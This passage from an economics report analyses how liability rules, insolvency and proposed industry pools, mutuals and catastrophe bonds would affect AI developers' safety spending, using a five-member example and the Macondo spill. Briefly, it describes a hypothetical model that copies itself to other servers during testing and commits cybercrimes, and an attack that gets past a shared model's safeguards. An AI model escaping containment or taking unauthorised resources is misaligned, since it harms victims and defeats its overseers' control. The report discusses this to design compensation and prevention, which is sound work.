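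A member that pays more than its share can often recover the excess from the others, a right called contribution. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, note that contribution may follow either equal shares or comparative fault. When everyone can pay, the contribution rule therefore sets θ, and joint and several liability mostly determines who pays first. Without contribution, and with victims who choose a defendant at random, each member would pay the full bill one time in five, for an average of $2 billion whether or not it had caused the accident.

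Members can also reallocate losses by contract. In a mutual waiver, each member gives up its claims against the others for damage to its own business. In an indemnity, one member promises to pay claims against another. Suppose that $2 billion of the $10 billion is damage to the five members' businesses, split equally among them, and the other $8 billion is harm to outsiders. With a waiver, the member that causes the accident pays the outsiders and bears its own $0.4 billion loss, a total of $8.4 billion, so θ is 0.84. If a lead firm also indemnifies a supplier against outsiders' claims, the supplier bears only $0.4 billion after its own accident, so its θ falls to 0.04 and it spends nothing on safety.

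| Rule | Payment after own accident | Payment after a partner's accident | θ | Safety spending | Yearly accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.2 | $35 million | 2.5% |
| By fault, always provable | $10 billion | Nothing | 1 | $115 million | 0.5% |
| By fault, provable half the time | $6 billion on average | $1 billion on average | 0.6 | $90 million | 0.83% |
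| Joint and several, with contribution by provable fault | $10 billion | Up to $10 billion, then repaid | 1 | $115 million | 0.5% |
| Joint and several, without contribution | $2 billion on average | $2 billion on average | 0.2 | $35 million | 2.5% |
| Mutual waiver | $8.4 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.84 | $106 million | 0.6% |
| Mutual waiver, and the lead firm indemnifies this member | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.04 | Nothing | 5% |

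The lead firm in the last row would have a strong reason to supervise the supplier, since it would pay for the supplier's mistakes. For instance, it could make the indemnity conditional on particular tests. An unconditional indemnity fully compensates victims but is the worst arrangement in the table for prevention.

### Why dividing the joint result is not enough

Fault-based shares work only if the members can find out who did what. Often they can see only that the joint product failed. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found that groups in this position face a free-rider problem that they cannot solve, however they divide the result among themselves.

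In the model, each member i chooses an effort at some private cost, and everyone's efforts together produce a joint result x. Since nobody can observe individual efforts, member i's payment s can depend only on x. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the model, writes the requirement that the group hand out exactly what it produces as

s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x, for every x

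The group does best if each member keeps working until one more unit of effort adds only as much to x, the total the members share, as it costs. A member will choose that level on its own only if it receives all of any small increase in x. But the payments always add up to x, so when x rises by a dollar, the payments rise by a dollar in total, and two members can't each receive all of it. The same is true of losses. If five members share a loss, one more dollar of harm costs them one dollar in total, but each would have to lose the full dollar to have the right incentive to prevent it.

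The group could give one member the full incentive to invest in safety by making it bear all the liability, but the other members would then have no incentive. This might suit a consortium in which one firm makes nearly all the safety decisions.

Holmstrom proposes bringing in an outside party, so the members' payments no longer have to add up to the result. In the five-member example, each member could owe an outside body $10 billion after any accident. The body would pay the victims $10 billion and keep the other $40 billion. Every member would then have θ = 1, and nobody would need to know which one caused the accident. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything they produce among their members.

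Such a scheme would be hard to run because the outside body would profit from accidents and the members would want to renegotiate after one. The penalties would also total five times the harm, which few groups could afford. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that the solution does not generally work when members dislike risk. He proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the result is bad. Boards of directors seem unlikely to sign such a contract, even though it removes the need for an outsider by letting the spared member receive what the others lose.

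Negligence law offers another solution, because a member that has taken enough care owes nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz analyse two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. If a court sets the standard of care at the best level for society and both firms can pay, joint and several liability leads both to comply. A firm that alone failed to meet the standard would have to pay for all the extra damage, which would cost it more than complying. If each firm were liable only for its own proportion, the careless firm would pay just part of the extra damage. The victim could not recover the rest, because the other firm had done nothing wrong.

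Under strict liability, where firms pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, both firms in this model dump too much waste. Each extra unit does more damage than the last, but the firms split the total cost by volume, so the other firm pays for some of the extra damage. Kornhauser and Revesz cite a rule by Miceli and Segerson that corrects this by charging each firm for the damage its own waste adds. The two payments then add up to more than the actual damage, so someone outside the group must again keep the difference.

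### Members with too little money

All these rules assume that a member can pay. A judgment-proof member can't pay the full damages it owes, so liability above its assets doesn't affect its decisions. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who would treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

In the five-member example, a member with $4 billion that is solely liable for its own accidents has θ = 0.4. It spends $69 million on safety and has a 1.25% yearly chance of an accident. A member with $1 billion or less spends nothing. This fits Shavell's general result that, under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care and those with more assets take more care.

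Firms with limited assets also have an incentive to take on projects they should avoid. Shavell describes a utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million. Similarly, a small AI company might release a dangerous model that a richer company would withhold.

A negligence rule also helps when members cannot pay for the full harm. Suppose a court requires $115 million of safety spending, and a member with $4 billion would escape liability by spending it. If the member ignores the standard, its best choice is to spend $69 million, which leaves expected liability of $50 million and a total cost of $119 million. Complying is $4 million cheaper. In this example, any member with more than about $3.7 billion would comply, even if it could not pay for a full $10 billion accident. But this depends on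 the court knowing the right standard and being able to check what the member did.

A judgment-proof member also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the $4 billion member bought cover for the full $10 billion, 60% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Shavell finds that a firm that cares only about average costs would buy no cover, and that a risk-averse firm would buy some only if its assets were above a certain level.

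Limited assets can also make safety spending slightly cheaper, because victims can no longer claim money already spent on precautions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees with Shavell that this effect matters little when accidents are unlikely. Each dollar of safety spending becomes about 1% cheaper for the $4 billion member.

Studies outside AI provide good evidence for the judgment-proof problem. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes Judson Boomhower's research on how the problem shaped the oil and gas industry. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, counts Boomhower's research among studies that find strong evidence of the problem in environmental liability.

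Firms can also try to become judgment-proof by hiring a nearly insolvent contractor for the dangerous work. *Liability and organizational choice* examines this strategy in the oil industry and explains why it can backfire. A contractor with few assets to lose takes less care, and the additional accidents may cost the hiring firm more than it saves. Oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill increased their liability. An AI consortium could try something similar by putting its model in a thinly funded joint company, but its members would face the same trade-off if courts or customers still held them responsible.

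### How one member's insolvency affects the others

Under joint and several liability, the members that can pay must cover the share of any member that can't. Kornhauser and Revesz show that this can make a solvent firm either more or less careful, depending on how much money it has.

Suppose two AI firms contribute equally to an accident that does $10 billion of harm. One could install a shutdown system that would limit the harm to $6 billion. If its partner can pay half, the system reduces the firm's bill from $5 billion to $3 billion. If the partner has nothing, the firm is liable for everything, and the system reduces its bill from $10 billion to $6 billion. But the firm can't pay more than its assets.

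| The firm's assets | What the system saves it in an accident if the partner can pay half | What the system saves it if the partner can pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The partner's insolvency doubles the incentive to install the system for the firm with $20 billion, but removes it for the firm with $4 billion, which would go bankrupt whether or not it had installed the system. Kornhauser and Revesz call this second result a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too. If each firm were liable only for its own half, the middle column would apply regardless of what the partner could pay. That rule would give the firm with $4 billion a stronger incentive and the firm with $20 billion a weaker one, so neither rule is better in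 every case.

The result depends on both firms contributing to the same harm. In the five-member example, accidents in different parts are separate, so when a bankrupt partner's accident adds to a solvent member's bill, the member can't reduce the added amount by making its own part safer. It could do so only by making the partner safer or leaving the consortium. A large payment for a partner's accident would also leave the member with less money at stake in any later accident of its own.

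### The wish to survive

Owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets, but Shavell's model counts only the current assets. Trout, Evans and Gilpatric (2017) add the lost profits to the model and distinguish between firms that might go bankrupt because of an accident and those that might go bankrupt because business is bad. In their model, a firm whose main danger is an accident may spend more on safety than a firm with unlimited assets would. If the main danger is poor profits, the firm may spend even less than Shavell's model predicts, because safety spending uses up money it needs to stay in business.

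The five-member example shows both effects, using invented figures. Suppose the member with $4 billion would also lose future profits worth $8 billion if it went bankrupt. An accident would then cost its owners $12 billion, more than the $10 billion of harm. The member would spend $124 million on safety, and its yearly accident probability would be 0.42%. Suppose instead that it has no such profits to protect and is so short of cash that each $1 million spent on safety hurts its prospects as much as losing $2 million. It would then spend only $35 million, and its yearly accident probability would be 2.5%.

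Two studies support the prediction for struggling firms. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 US firms that discharged pollutants into public waterways and later went bankrupt. The rate at which they exceeded their permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms had more spills when their cash flow was low. Spills also increased after outside events reduced firms' financial resources and decreased after outside events increased those resources.

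These results suggest that a shortage of cash reduces care, but they don't separate a firm's wish to survive from other possible causes. A firm with little cash may be unable to borrow for repairs, for example. A lack of assets alone also doesn't easily explain the recovery Ohlrogge found after bankruptcy filings, because a bankrupt firm still has few assets to lose.

AI developers could fall on either side of this model. A company with a valuable business has a lot to lose from a catastrophic accident, while a start-up that needs a successful launch to raise its next round of funding may fear launching late more than it fears an accident. Evans and Gilpatric mostly assume that profits cluster around one typical outcome. Trout notes that they accept this could be unrealistic for a firm betting on a major new product, which may succeed or fail. In that case, a firm with more assets does not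 always take more care.

### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP owned 65% of the project, Anadarko 25% and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui Oil Exploration, 10%.

BP was the operator, so it designed the well and directed the drilling. Anadarko and MOEX approved budgets, paid their share of the costs and could follow data from the well remotely, but they had no authority over daily decisions on the rig. In 2011, Judge Carl Barbier dismissed negligence claims against them because they had not controlled the operation.

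The companies' agreement divided costs by ownership share, unless the operator's gross negligence or wilful misconduct had caused them. BP billed its partners for their shares, but Anadarko refused to pay and accused BP of gross negligence. Both partners eventually settled.

| Company | Share of the project | What it paid |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 65% | About $65 billion, by its own estimate in 2018 |
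| Anadarko | 25% | $4 billion to BP and a civil penalty of $159.5 million |
| MOEX | 10% | $1.065 billion to BP and $90 million to settle civil penalty claims |

The two partners owned 35% of the well but paid only about 8% of the total. In return, BP agreed to cover most compensation claims against them, though not fines. Costs were initially divided by ownership, but the final split was much closer to one based on fault. Anadarko still had to pay a penalty as a co-owner, although it had not run the well.

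Sharing losses with partners probably explains little of BP's behaviour before the accident. Even if BP had expected them to pay their full 35%, its θ would have been 0.65. In the five-member example, that gives spending of $94 million, not far below the benchmark of $115 million. BP's managers may have underestimated the danger or expected the law to limit what BP owed, and either could happen without a consortium. The case is better evidence about the partners, which had billions of dollars at stake and some access to information but no power to stop the work.

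BP's contract with Transocean, which owned the rig at Macondo, also included an indemnity that made BP responsible for pollution from the well below the water's surface. Barbier ruled in 2012 that the indemnity covered compensation claims against Transocean even if Transocean had been grossly negligent, but not civil penalties or punitive damages. In 2014 he assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. By then Transocean had agreed to pay $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties. Penalties that a firm can't pass to its partners therefore preserve some of its incentive to be careful, even when an indemnity covers most of the harm.

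### AI developers and deployers

At Macondo, the contracts identified an operator, and courts could draw on established pollution law. For AI, neither the operator nor the law is as clear. The company that develops a model is often different from the company that deploys it in a product, and both companies' choices affect how the model behaves. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that there were few legal precedents on who must pay for damage by AI agents or how careful developers have to be. It was also unclear whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

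The US administration has made existing liability law central to its approach to AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that it would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, his new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It did not specify the consequences for companies that don't. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable.

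This uncertainty can weaken incentives even if the victims would eventually recover everything. Suppose a developer and a deployer could each face a $10 billion claim, and each believes there is only a 20% chance that a court will blame it rather than the other. Each will act as if θ were 0.2 and spend $35 million. If each were convinced that it would have to pay, each would spend $115 million, even though a court might make only one of them pay. Firms that are confident in their lawyers are more likely to expect the other firm to be blamed.

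A clear standard of care would encourage safety more than a fixed split of the damages. As with Holmstrom's teams, a developer and a deployer that divide the loss can't both face all of it, but a negligence rule could give each a full incentive to meet its own standard. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that US courts could build such a standard from voluntary guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Courts need not accept common practice as good enough. In a 1932 case, the court held that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver, although going without one was common. A receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo.

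Kierans and colleagues would leave more of the responsibility with developers. They point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and suggest that AI companies should likewise be liable for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. This would suit risks that only the developer can reduce, such as the theft of a model. It would work less well when a deployer gives a model access to bank accounts without testing it, since the deployer would have little reason to be more careful if the developer paid for all the harm.

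The European Union has no special liability law for AI, having abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. However, its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. If a developer and a deployer were both liable for an injury, the victim could recover full compensation from either one without waiting for them to settle their shares.

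Some of the worst accidents may involve no deployer. Trout describes a hypothetical model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The developer would be the obvious defendant, unless it had hired a contractor to run the test. The two might dispute who was responsible for containing the model, and a small testing company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm.

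## Collective backstops proposed for AI firms

Insurance normally helps cover accidents that cost more than the responsible firm can pay. AI firms can buy very little insurance, and since 2025 several authors have proposed substitutes that would draw money from other AI firms, investors or the government. None exists yet, so the comparison below relies on the proposals and the five-member example.

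### The gap in insurance cover

Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the same reporter that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in overstating demand, but what is known about the companies' cover supports him. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at no more than $300 million, though sources disputed even that figure. By then Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case, partly from its own funds.

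On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public the registration statement for its initial public offering. In it, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also called the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving" and warned investors of possible "significant uninsured losses", according to the National Law Review. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't infer from the warning how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

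Insurers are preparing to remove AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, published two optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for both bodily injury and claims such as defamation, while the other leaves bodily injury covered, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and few policies seem to contain one so far. Most AI cover today is accidental. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

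Insurers have little past data for setting prices, and they worry that a single failure could affect many customers at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He worries more about a flaw in a widely used model leading to thousands of claims against the businesses that rely on it. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different types of insurance.

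An uninsured firm pays for its own accidents until its money runs out, so the shortage of insurance does not by itself make developers careless. Once the money is gone, however, victims go uncompensated. The firm also misses the scrutiny of an insurer with money at stake, since insurers that cover AI models often run simulations first to see how frequently the models fail. An ideal backstop would provide both compensation and inspection, while leaving the firm with as much to lose as before.

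*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for insuring AI agents, suggests that catastrophic risks may need special arrangements such as a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, new liability rules and government backstops. The proposals below include versions of all four.

### Who would pay for a $10 billion accident

Suppose one of the five members in the earlier example causes $10 billion of harm and a court holds that member liable for the full amount. Each of the five has $4 billion, and the liable member has no insurance. Without a backstop, the victims lose $6 billion.

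Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would require the other members to pay the $6 billion that the responsible member cannot. He models the plan on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. The simplest version has an exhaustion threshold, which means the other members pay only after the responsible member has paid all it can. That member pays the first $4 billion, and the other four split the rest in proportion to their riskiness, or $1.5 billion each if they are equally risky. Victims would bear any loss that the other four could not cover, unless the government stepped in. If the responsible member had commercial insurance, its insurer would pay before the other firms did, as Friedman explains in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*.

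Frontier AI firms would have to join the pool, but they would pay into it only after an accident, through retrospective premiums. This spares firms from setting aside billions of dollars for an accident that may never happen, but victims would depend on the other firms still having the money.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual owned by the frontier AI companies. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared safety research. The paper argues that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage the risks of frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would have a reason to investigate because its own money would be at stake. It would also have a reason to fund research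 that no member would pay for alone, since it would cover accidents at all of them.

In an ordinary mutual, the responsible member pays a deductible, the mutual pays next from its premiums, and reinsurers or extra charges on the members cover the rest. Prevention depends heavily on the size of the deductible. If it were $1 billion in the example, the responsible member's θ would be only 0.1, and the member would spend nothing on safety unless the mutual's standards or premiums gave it another reason to. A mutual can therefore improve safety only if it inspects its members well.

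The authors also have a commercial interest in AI insurance because they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist co-founded. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he completed the research behind that article before he joined and that the company did not fund it. The three make a broader case for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, using as their model the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. They credit it with encouraging people to build in brick and spreading fire-prevention practices.

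*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes dividing losses into three tiers. The first is private liability insurance, which frontier developers would have to buy. The second is an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the third is federally backed reinsurance for extreme losses. After a $10 billion accident, the private insurer would therefore pay up to its policy limit, and the government would probably pay most of the rest.

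Unlike Friedman's, Stetler's industry pool covers routine accidents. Members could usually pay for those themselves, so pooling them is more likely to lower θ. But routine losses produce data, and the pool could raise a member's charges after repeated claims. For extreme losses, Stetler relies on safety conditions that a developer would have to meet to qualify for cover. Without them, a developer that paid only a small deductible would have little financial reason to prevent the accidents that taxpayers paid for.

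*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes separate insurance pools for finance, healthcare and human resources, modelled on shipowners' clubs. Both the firms that sell AI systems and the larger firms that deploy them would have to join. Each pool would cover claims up to $50 million, all the pools together would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that. In the paper's $10 billion example, the victims' sector pool would pay $50 million, the pools together would pay $450 million, and reinsurers would pay the remaining $9.5 billion. That is more than the shipowners have arranged. According to Afroze, their clubs buy reinsurance for claims up to $3.1 billion and have agreements among themselves that raise the final limit to about $9 billion.

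Victims would claim directly from Afroze's pools without having to prove fault. A pool would then recover its costs from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm. This gets money to victims sooner, but prevention would depend on the pool's ability to prove negligence. If the pool required $115 million of safety spending, the benchmark in the example, a member with $4 billion would save money by complying only when the pool could recover from it in at least 92% of the accidents caused by its noncompliance. If the pool succeeded only half the time, the member would do better to ignore the requirement and spend $35 million. Afroze suggests that mutual clubs avoid moral hazard because everyone pays for a large loss. Sharing losses does give members a reason to watch one another, but it also creates the moral hazard.

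#### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

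AI Frontiers estimates an average yearly loss of 2% of the money invested. Investors would also want a premium of four to six times that loss, because the risk is new and hard to model. The developer would therefore pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. The authors think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. In an example with $10 billion in harm, the initial fund would cover at most 5%. Bondholders would pay up to $500 million, the responsible member would pay $4 billion, and victims would still lose $5.5 billion.

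Bonds of this size would hardly affect moral hazard. The responsible member would lose its whole $4 billion with or without them, so its θ would stay at 0.4. For a member that could pay the full $10 billion, θ would fall only from 1 to 0.95, and its safety spending would fall from $115 million to about $113 million.

To encourage safety, the proposal would raise or lower each developer's coupon according to an independent index of its precautions. With coupons of about $10 million, the incentive would be modest. For the member with $4 billion, raising safety spending from $69 million to the benchmark would cost $46 million a year and reduce its own expected losses by $30 million. Abolishing its coupon entirely would not cover the remaining $16 million.

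A bond could pay out after a court award, after a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorised resources, or once industry-wide AI losses passed a set level. Courts are accurate but slow. A measurable event allows faster payment, but it is hard to specify in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. An industry-wide trigger avoids disputes about who was responsible, but the authors concede that it could weaken each developer's incentive by spreading the cost of one firm's failure over all of them. They suggest combining triggers, for example by setting money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court has confirmed liability.

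AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk of catastrophe is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also avoid them because they find the trigger unclear or already own too many AI shares.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays, in order | Limit | When the money comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman: shared residual liability | Damages above what the firm can pay, or above another set amount | Responsible firm, other AI firms, victims | What the other firms can pay | After the loss |
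| Trout, Kvist and Dattani: mutual | In an ordinary mutual, a claim above the deductible | Responsible firm's deductible, mutual, then reinsurers or members | The mutual's funds, reinsurance and members' extra payments | Mostly before, some after |
| Stetler: three tiers | An insured loss, with a separate tier for extreme ones | Private insurer, industry pool for recurring losses, government for extreme ones | Policy limits, then the limit of federal support | Premiums before, federal money after |
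| Afroze: sector pools | Harm that meets the pool's criteria, without proof of fault | Sector pool, all pools, reinsurers; negligent members repay | $500 million, plus reinsurance | Contributions before, repayment after |
| AI Frontiers: catastrophe bonds | Court award, measurable event or industry-wide losses | Bondholders, then the responsible firm and victims | $350 million to $500 million at first | Before the loss |

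### Where the backstop should start to pay

A pool can compensate victims in full at any retention, as long as the other members have the money. But the retention determines how much the responsible member has to lose, and so how much it spends on safety. The table shows this for a member with $4 billion when the other four members split losses above the retention equally.

| Retention | Each other member pays | θ | Safety spending | Yearly accident probability |
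|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.25 billion | 0.1 | Nothing | 5% |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.2 | $35 million | 2.5% |
| $3 billion | $1.75 billion | 0.3 | $55 million | 1.67% |
| $4 billion, all it has | $1.5 billion | 0.4 | $69 million | 1.25% |

Sharing every loss equally from the first dollar has the same effect as a $2 billion retention, so accidents are twice as likely as without a pool. An exhaustion threshold does not change the firm's safety spending, because the firm loses its whole $4 billion with or without the pool. Victims receive all $10 billion under both rules.

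An exhaustion threshold costs the group much less than sharing from the first dollar. Safety spending and expected accident losses for each part of the system total $194 million a year with the threshold and $285 million with sharing from the first dollar, compared with $165 million at the benchmark. The remaining $29 million difference comes from the judgment-proof problem, which an exhaustion threshold neither worsens nor solves.

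Friedman also considers three other triggers: a fixed amount, a percentage of the firm's ability to pay, or a decision by a public authority. A fixed amount would affect rich and poor members differently. If the pool paid everything above $4 billion, a member with $4 billion would be as careful as before. For a member with $20 billion, which would otherwise pay for the whole accident, θ would fall from 1 to 0.4 and spending from $115 million to $69 million. A percentage would make richer firms pay more, but only a trigger of full exhaustion ensures that the pool never covers a loss the firm could have paid.

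### Friedman's answers to moral hazard

Friedman accepts that firms might take more risks if others paid for their failures. His main answer is the exhaustion threshold, which he compares to a deductible. He adds that moral hazard already exists under ordinary liability law, because victims bear whatever a firm can't pay. He argues that his plan only moves this cost from victims to the rest of the industry. He is right in the example, as long as the responsible firm must use up its own money first. If the pool pays sooner, it also covers losses that the firm would otherwise have borne.

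Despite this, Friedman would sometimes let the pool pay before a firm fails. The firm might be close to an important safety breakthrough, or best placed to prevent harm elsewhere in the industry. Its failure could also send its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors. These are good reasons to keep a laboratory running, but not necessarily to protect its shareholders, since a bankruptcy court can keep a company in business while its shareholders lose their investment. Any firm in trouble would also have reason to claim its research was indispensable, and the authority making the exception would have little time to check.

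Saving the shareholders also removes the incentive that comes from wanting to survive. In the earlier example, a firm with $4 billion spent $124 million on safety because it wanted to protect $8 billion of future profits. If the pool paid the last $6 billion of a $10 billion accident and kept the firm alive, the owners would lose only $4 billion, and the firm would spend $69 million on safety.

Friedman's proposal to make the pool's payments repayable loans addresses this well. If the same firm had to repay the $6 billion from its future profits, the accident would cost its owners the full $10 billion, and it would spend $115 million on safety, matching the benchmark. But the loan works only if the firm has enough future profits and the pool insists on repayment. A firm with poor prospects could promise to repay and then go bankrupt. Even a firm able to repay would have just $2 billion left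 to lose in a second accident, which would justify only $35 million of safety spending. Friedman also suggests denying government grants and regulatory safe harbours to firms that trigger the pool, which would add a penalty that lenders could not forgive.

Friedman's other answer is that firms would pressure one another to be careful because they would share the cost of accidents. If moral hazard made a firm more reckless, its peers would have even more reason to intervene, so he calls the remaining moral hazard a possible "feature, not a bug". The example gives some idea of how strong this pressure could be. With an exhaustion threshold and every firm spending $69 million on safety, each firm expects to pay an average of $75 million a year for accidents at the other four, which is more than it spends on its own safety.

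The peers would also gain from paying a firm to be more careful. If one firm raised its safety spending to the benchmark, its four peers' expected payments would fall by a total of $45 million a year, or about $11 million each. The firm would need $16 million in compensation. No single peer would want to pay that much, but if the four split it, each would pay $4 million and come out ahead. Shared liability therefore gives firms a strong financial reason to supervise one another, but each could still free-ride on supervision that the others pay for. Firms would also need access to their rivals' systems and the power to change them.

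Friedman hopes firms would respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on audits or setting up their own mutuals, as many large US law firms have done. He would write an antitrust exemption into the law so they could do this without fear of being sued. He also wants safer firms to owe less when a rival fails. But the inputs he proposes, such as computing power, parameter count and AI revenue, mostly measure a firm's size, and a firm could double its testing without changing any of them.

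### When the pool cannot pay

A pool that covers only what a firm legally owes pays nothing if the courts don't find the firm liable. Friedman acknowledges that his plan would lose its effect in that case. If the firm with $4 billion expects a court to hold it liable only half the time, it spends $35 million on safety instead of $69 million, however well the pool is designed. Half the victims also receive nothing. Afroze's pools would still compensate victims in these cases, and a bond that pays out after a measurable event could too. But neither would restore the firm's incentive to spend on safety unless someone could make the firm pay afterwards.

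The other members also need enough money. After one $10 billion accident in the example, the responsible member has nothing left and the other four have $2.5 billion each. With less to lose, each of the four has a θ of 0.25. Unless they rebuild their funds, they cut safety spending from $69 million to $46 million, and the yearly chance of an accident in each part rises from 1.25% to 2%. A second accident would use up everything the group has. Collecting the money over several years would lessen these effects, but victims would have to wait or a lender would have to advance the money.

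Some real developers are far richer than the members in the example. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its share sale in November was expected to raise another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Friedman wrote in 2025 that probably no AI firm could pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which he put at $125 billion. Anthropic now seems to have that much, although not all of it would necessarily reach victims. The company has committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for the remaining assets.

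If Anthropic could pay $200 billion, an exhaustion threshold would leave it fully responsible for a $10 billion accident, and the pool would pay nothing. Five firms of that size could pay $1 trillion together, so their pool would be most useful for accidents costing between $200 billion and $1 trillion. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than such a pool could cover. A pool that also included small start-ups would pay out much more often, mainly with the large firms' money.

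#### Accidents that strike every member at once

Pools work best when accidents are independent. If each of the five members has a 1.25% chance of an accident each year, two or more will have accidents in only about 0.15% of years. Almost every year with an accident would have only one, which the pool could pay for.

This changes if the members all share a flaw. Suppose the five members use the same base model, and an attacker finds a way past its safeguards that works on all of their systems. If each system causes $10 billion of harm, the total is $50 billion, while the members have $20 billion between them. The victims receive $20 billion with or without the pool, because every member has to spend all its money on its own accident and has nothing left for the others.

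In July 2024, a malfunction in software from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals, banks and many of the largest US companies at once. Afroze cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage worldwide. AI systems could also fail together, because many businesses build on a few models. Members of a consortium that jointly builds a model are therefore poorly suited to pooling losses with one another, even though they probably understand one another's risks unusually well. They would be safer pooling with firms that use different models, suppliers and security contractors.

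Money from outside the industry would still be available after a shared failure. A catastrophe bond already holds investors' money in safe assets, so it could pay victims even if the developers were insolvent. But $500 million would cover just 1% of a $50 billion loss, and investors may be reluctant to provide much more. AI Frontiers notes that AI shares would probably fall sharply after such an accident, so bondholders who also owned those shares would lose money on both. Some might protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. Even so, victims would bear most of a very large shared loss unless the government paid, as it would in Stetler's third tier.

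## How common funds changed risk-taking in banking, insurance and clearing

Nobody can yet observe whether an AI pool makes its members careless, but banks and insurers have paid for one another's failures for generations. Researchers have compared how much risk these firms took with more protection and with less. The studies measure financial risk, such as how often banks get into difficulty, rather than spending on safety. Most find that firms took more risk when a common fund covered their failures, though the effect depended heavily on whom the fund rescued and who monitored the firms.

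### Insurance guaranty funds in the United States

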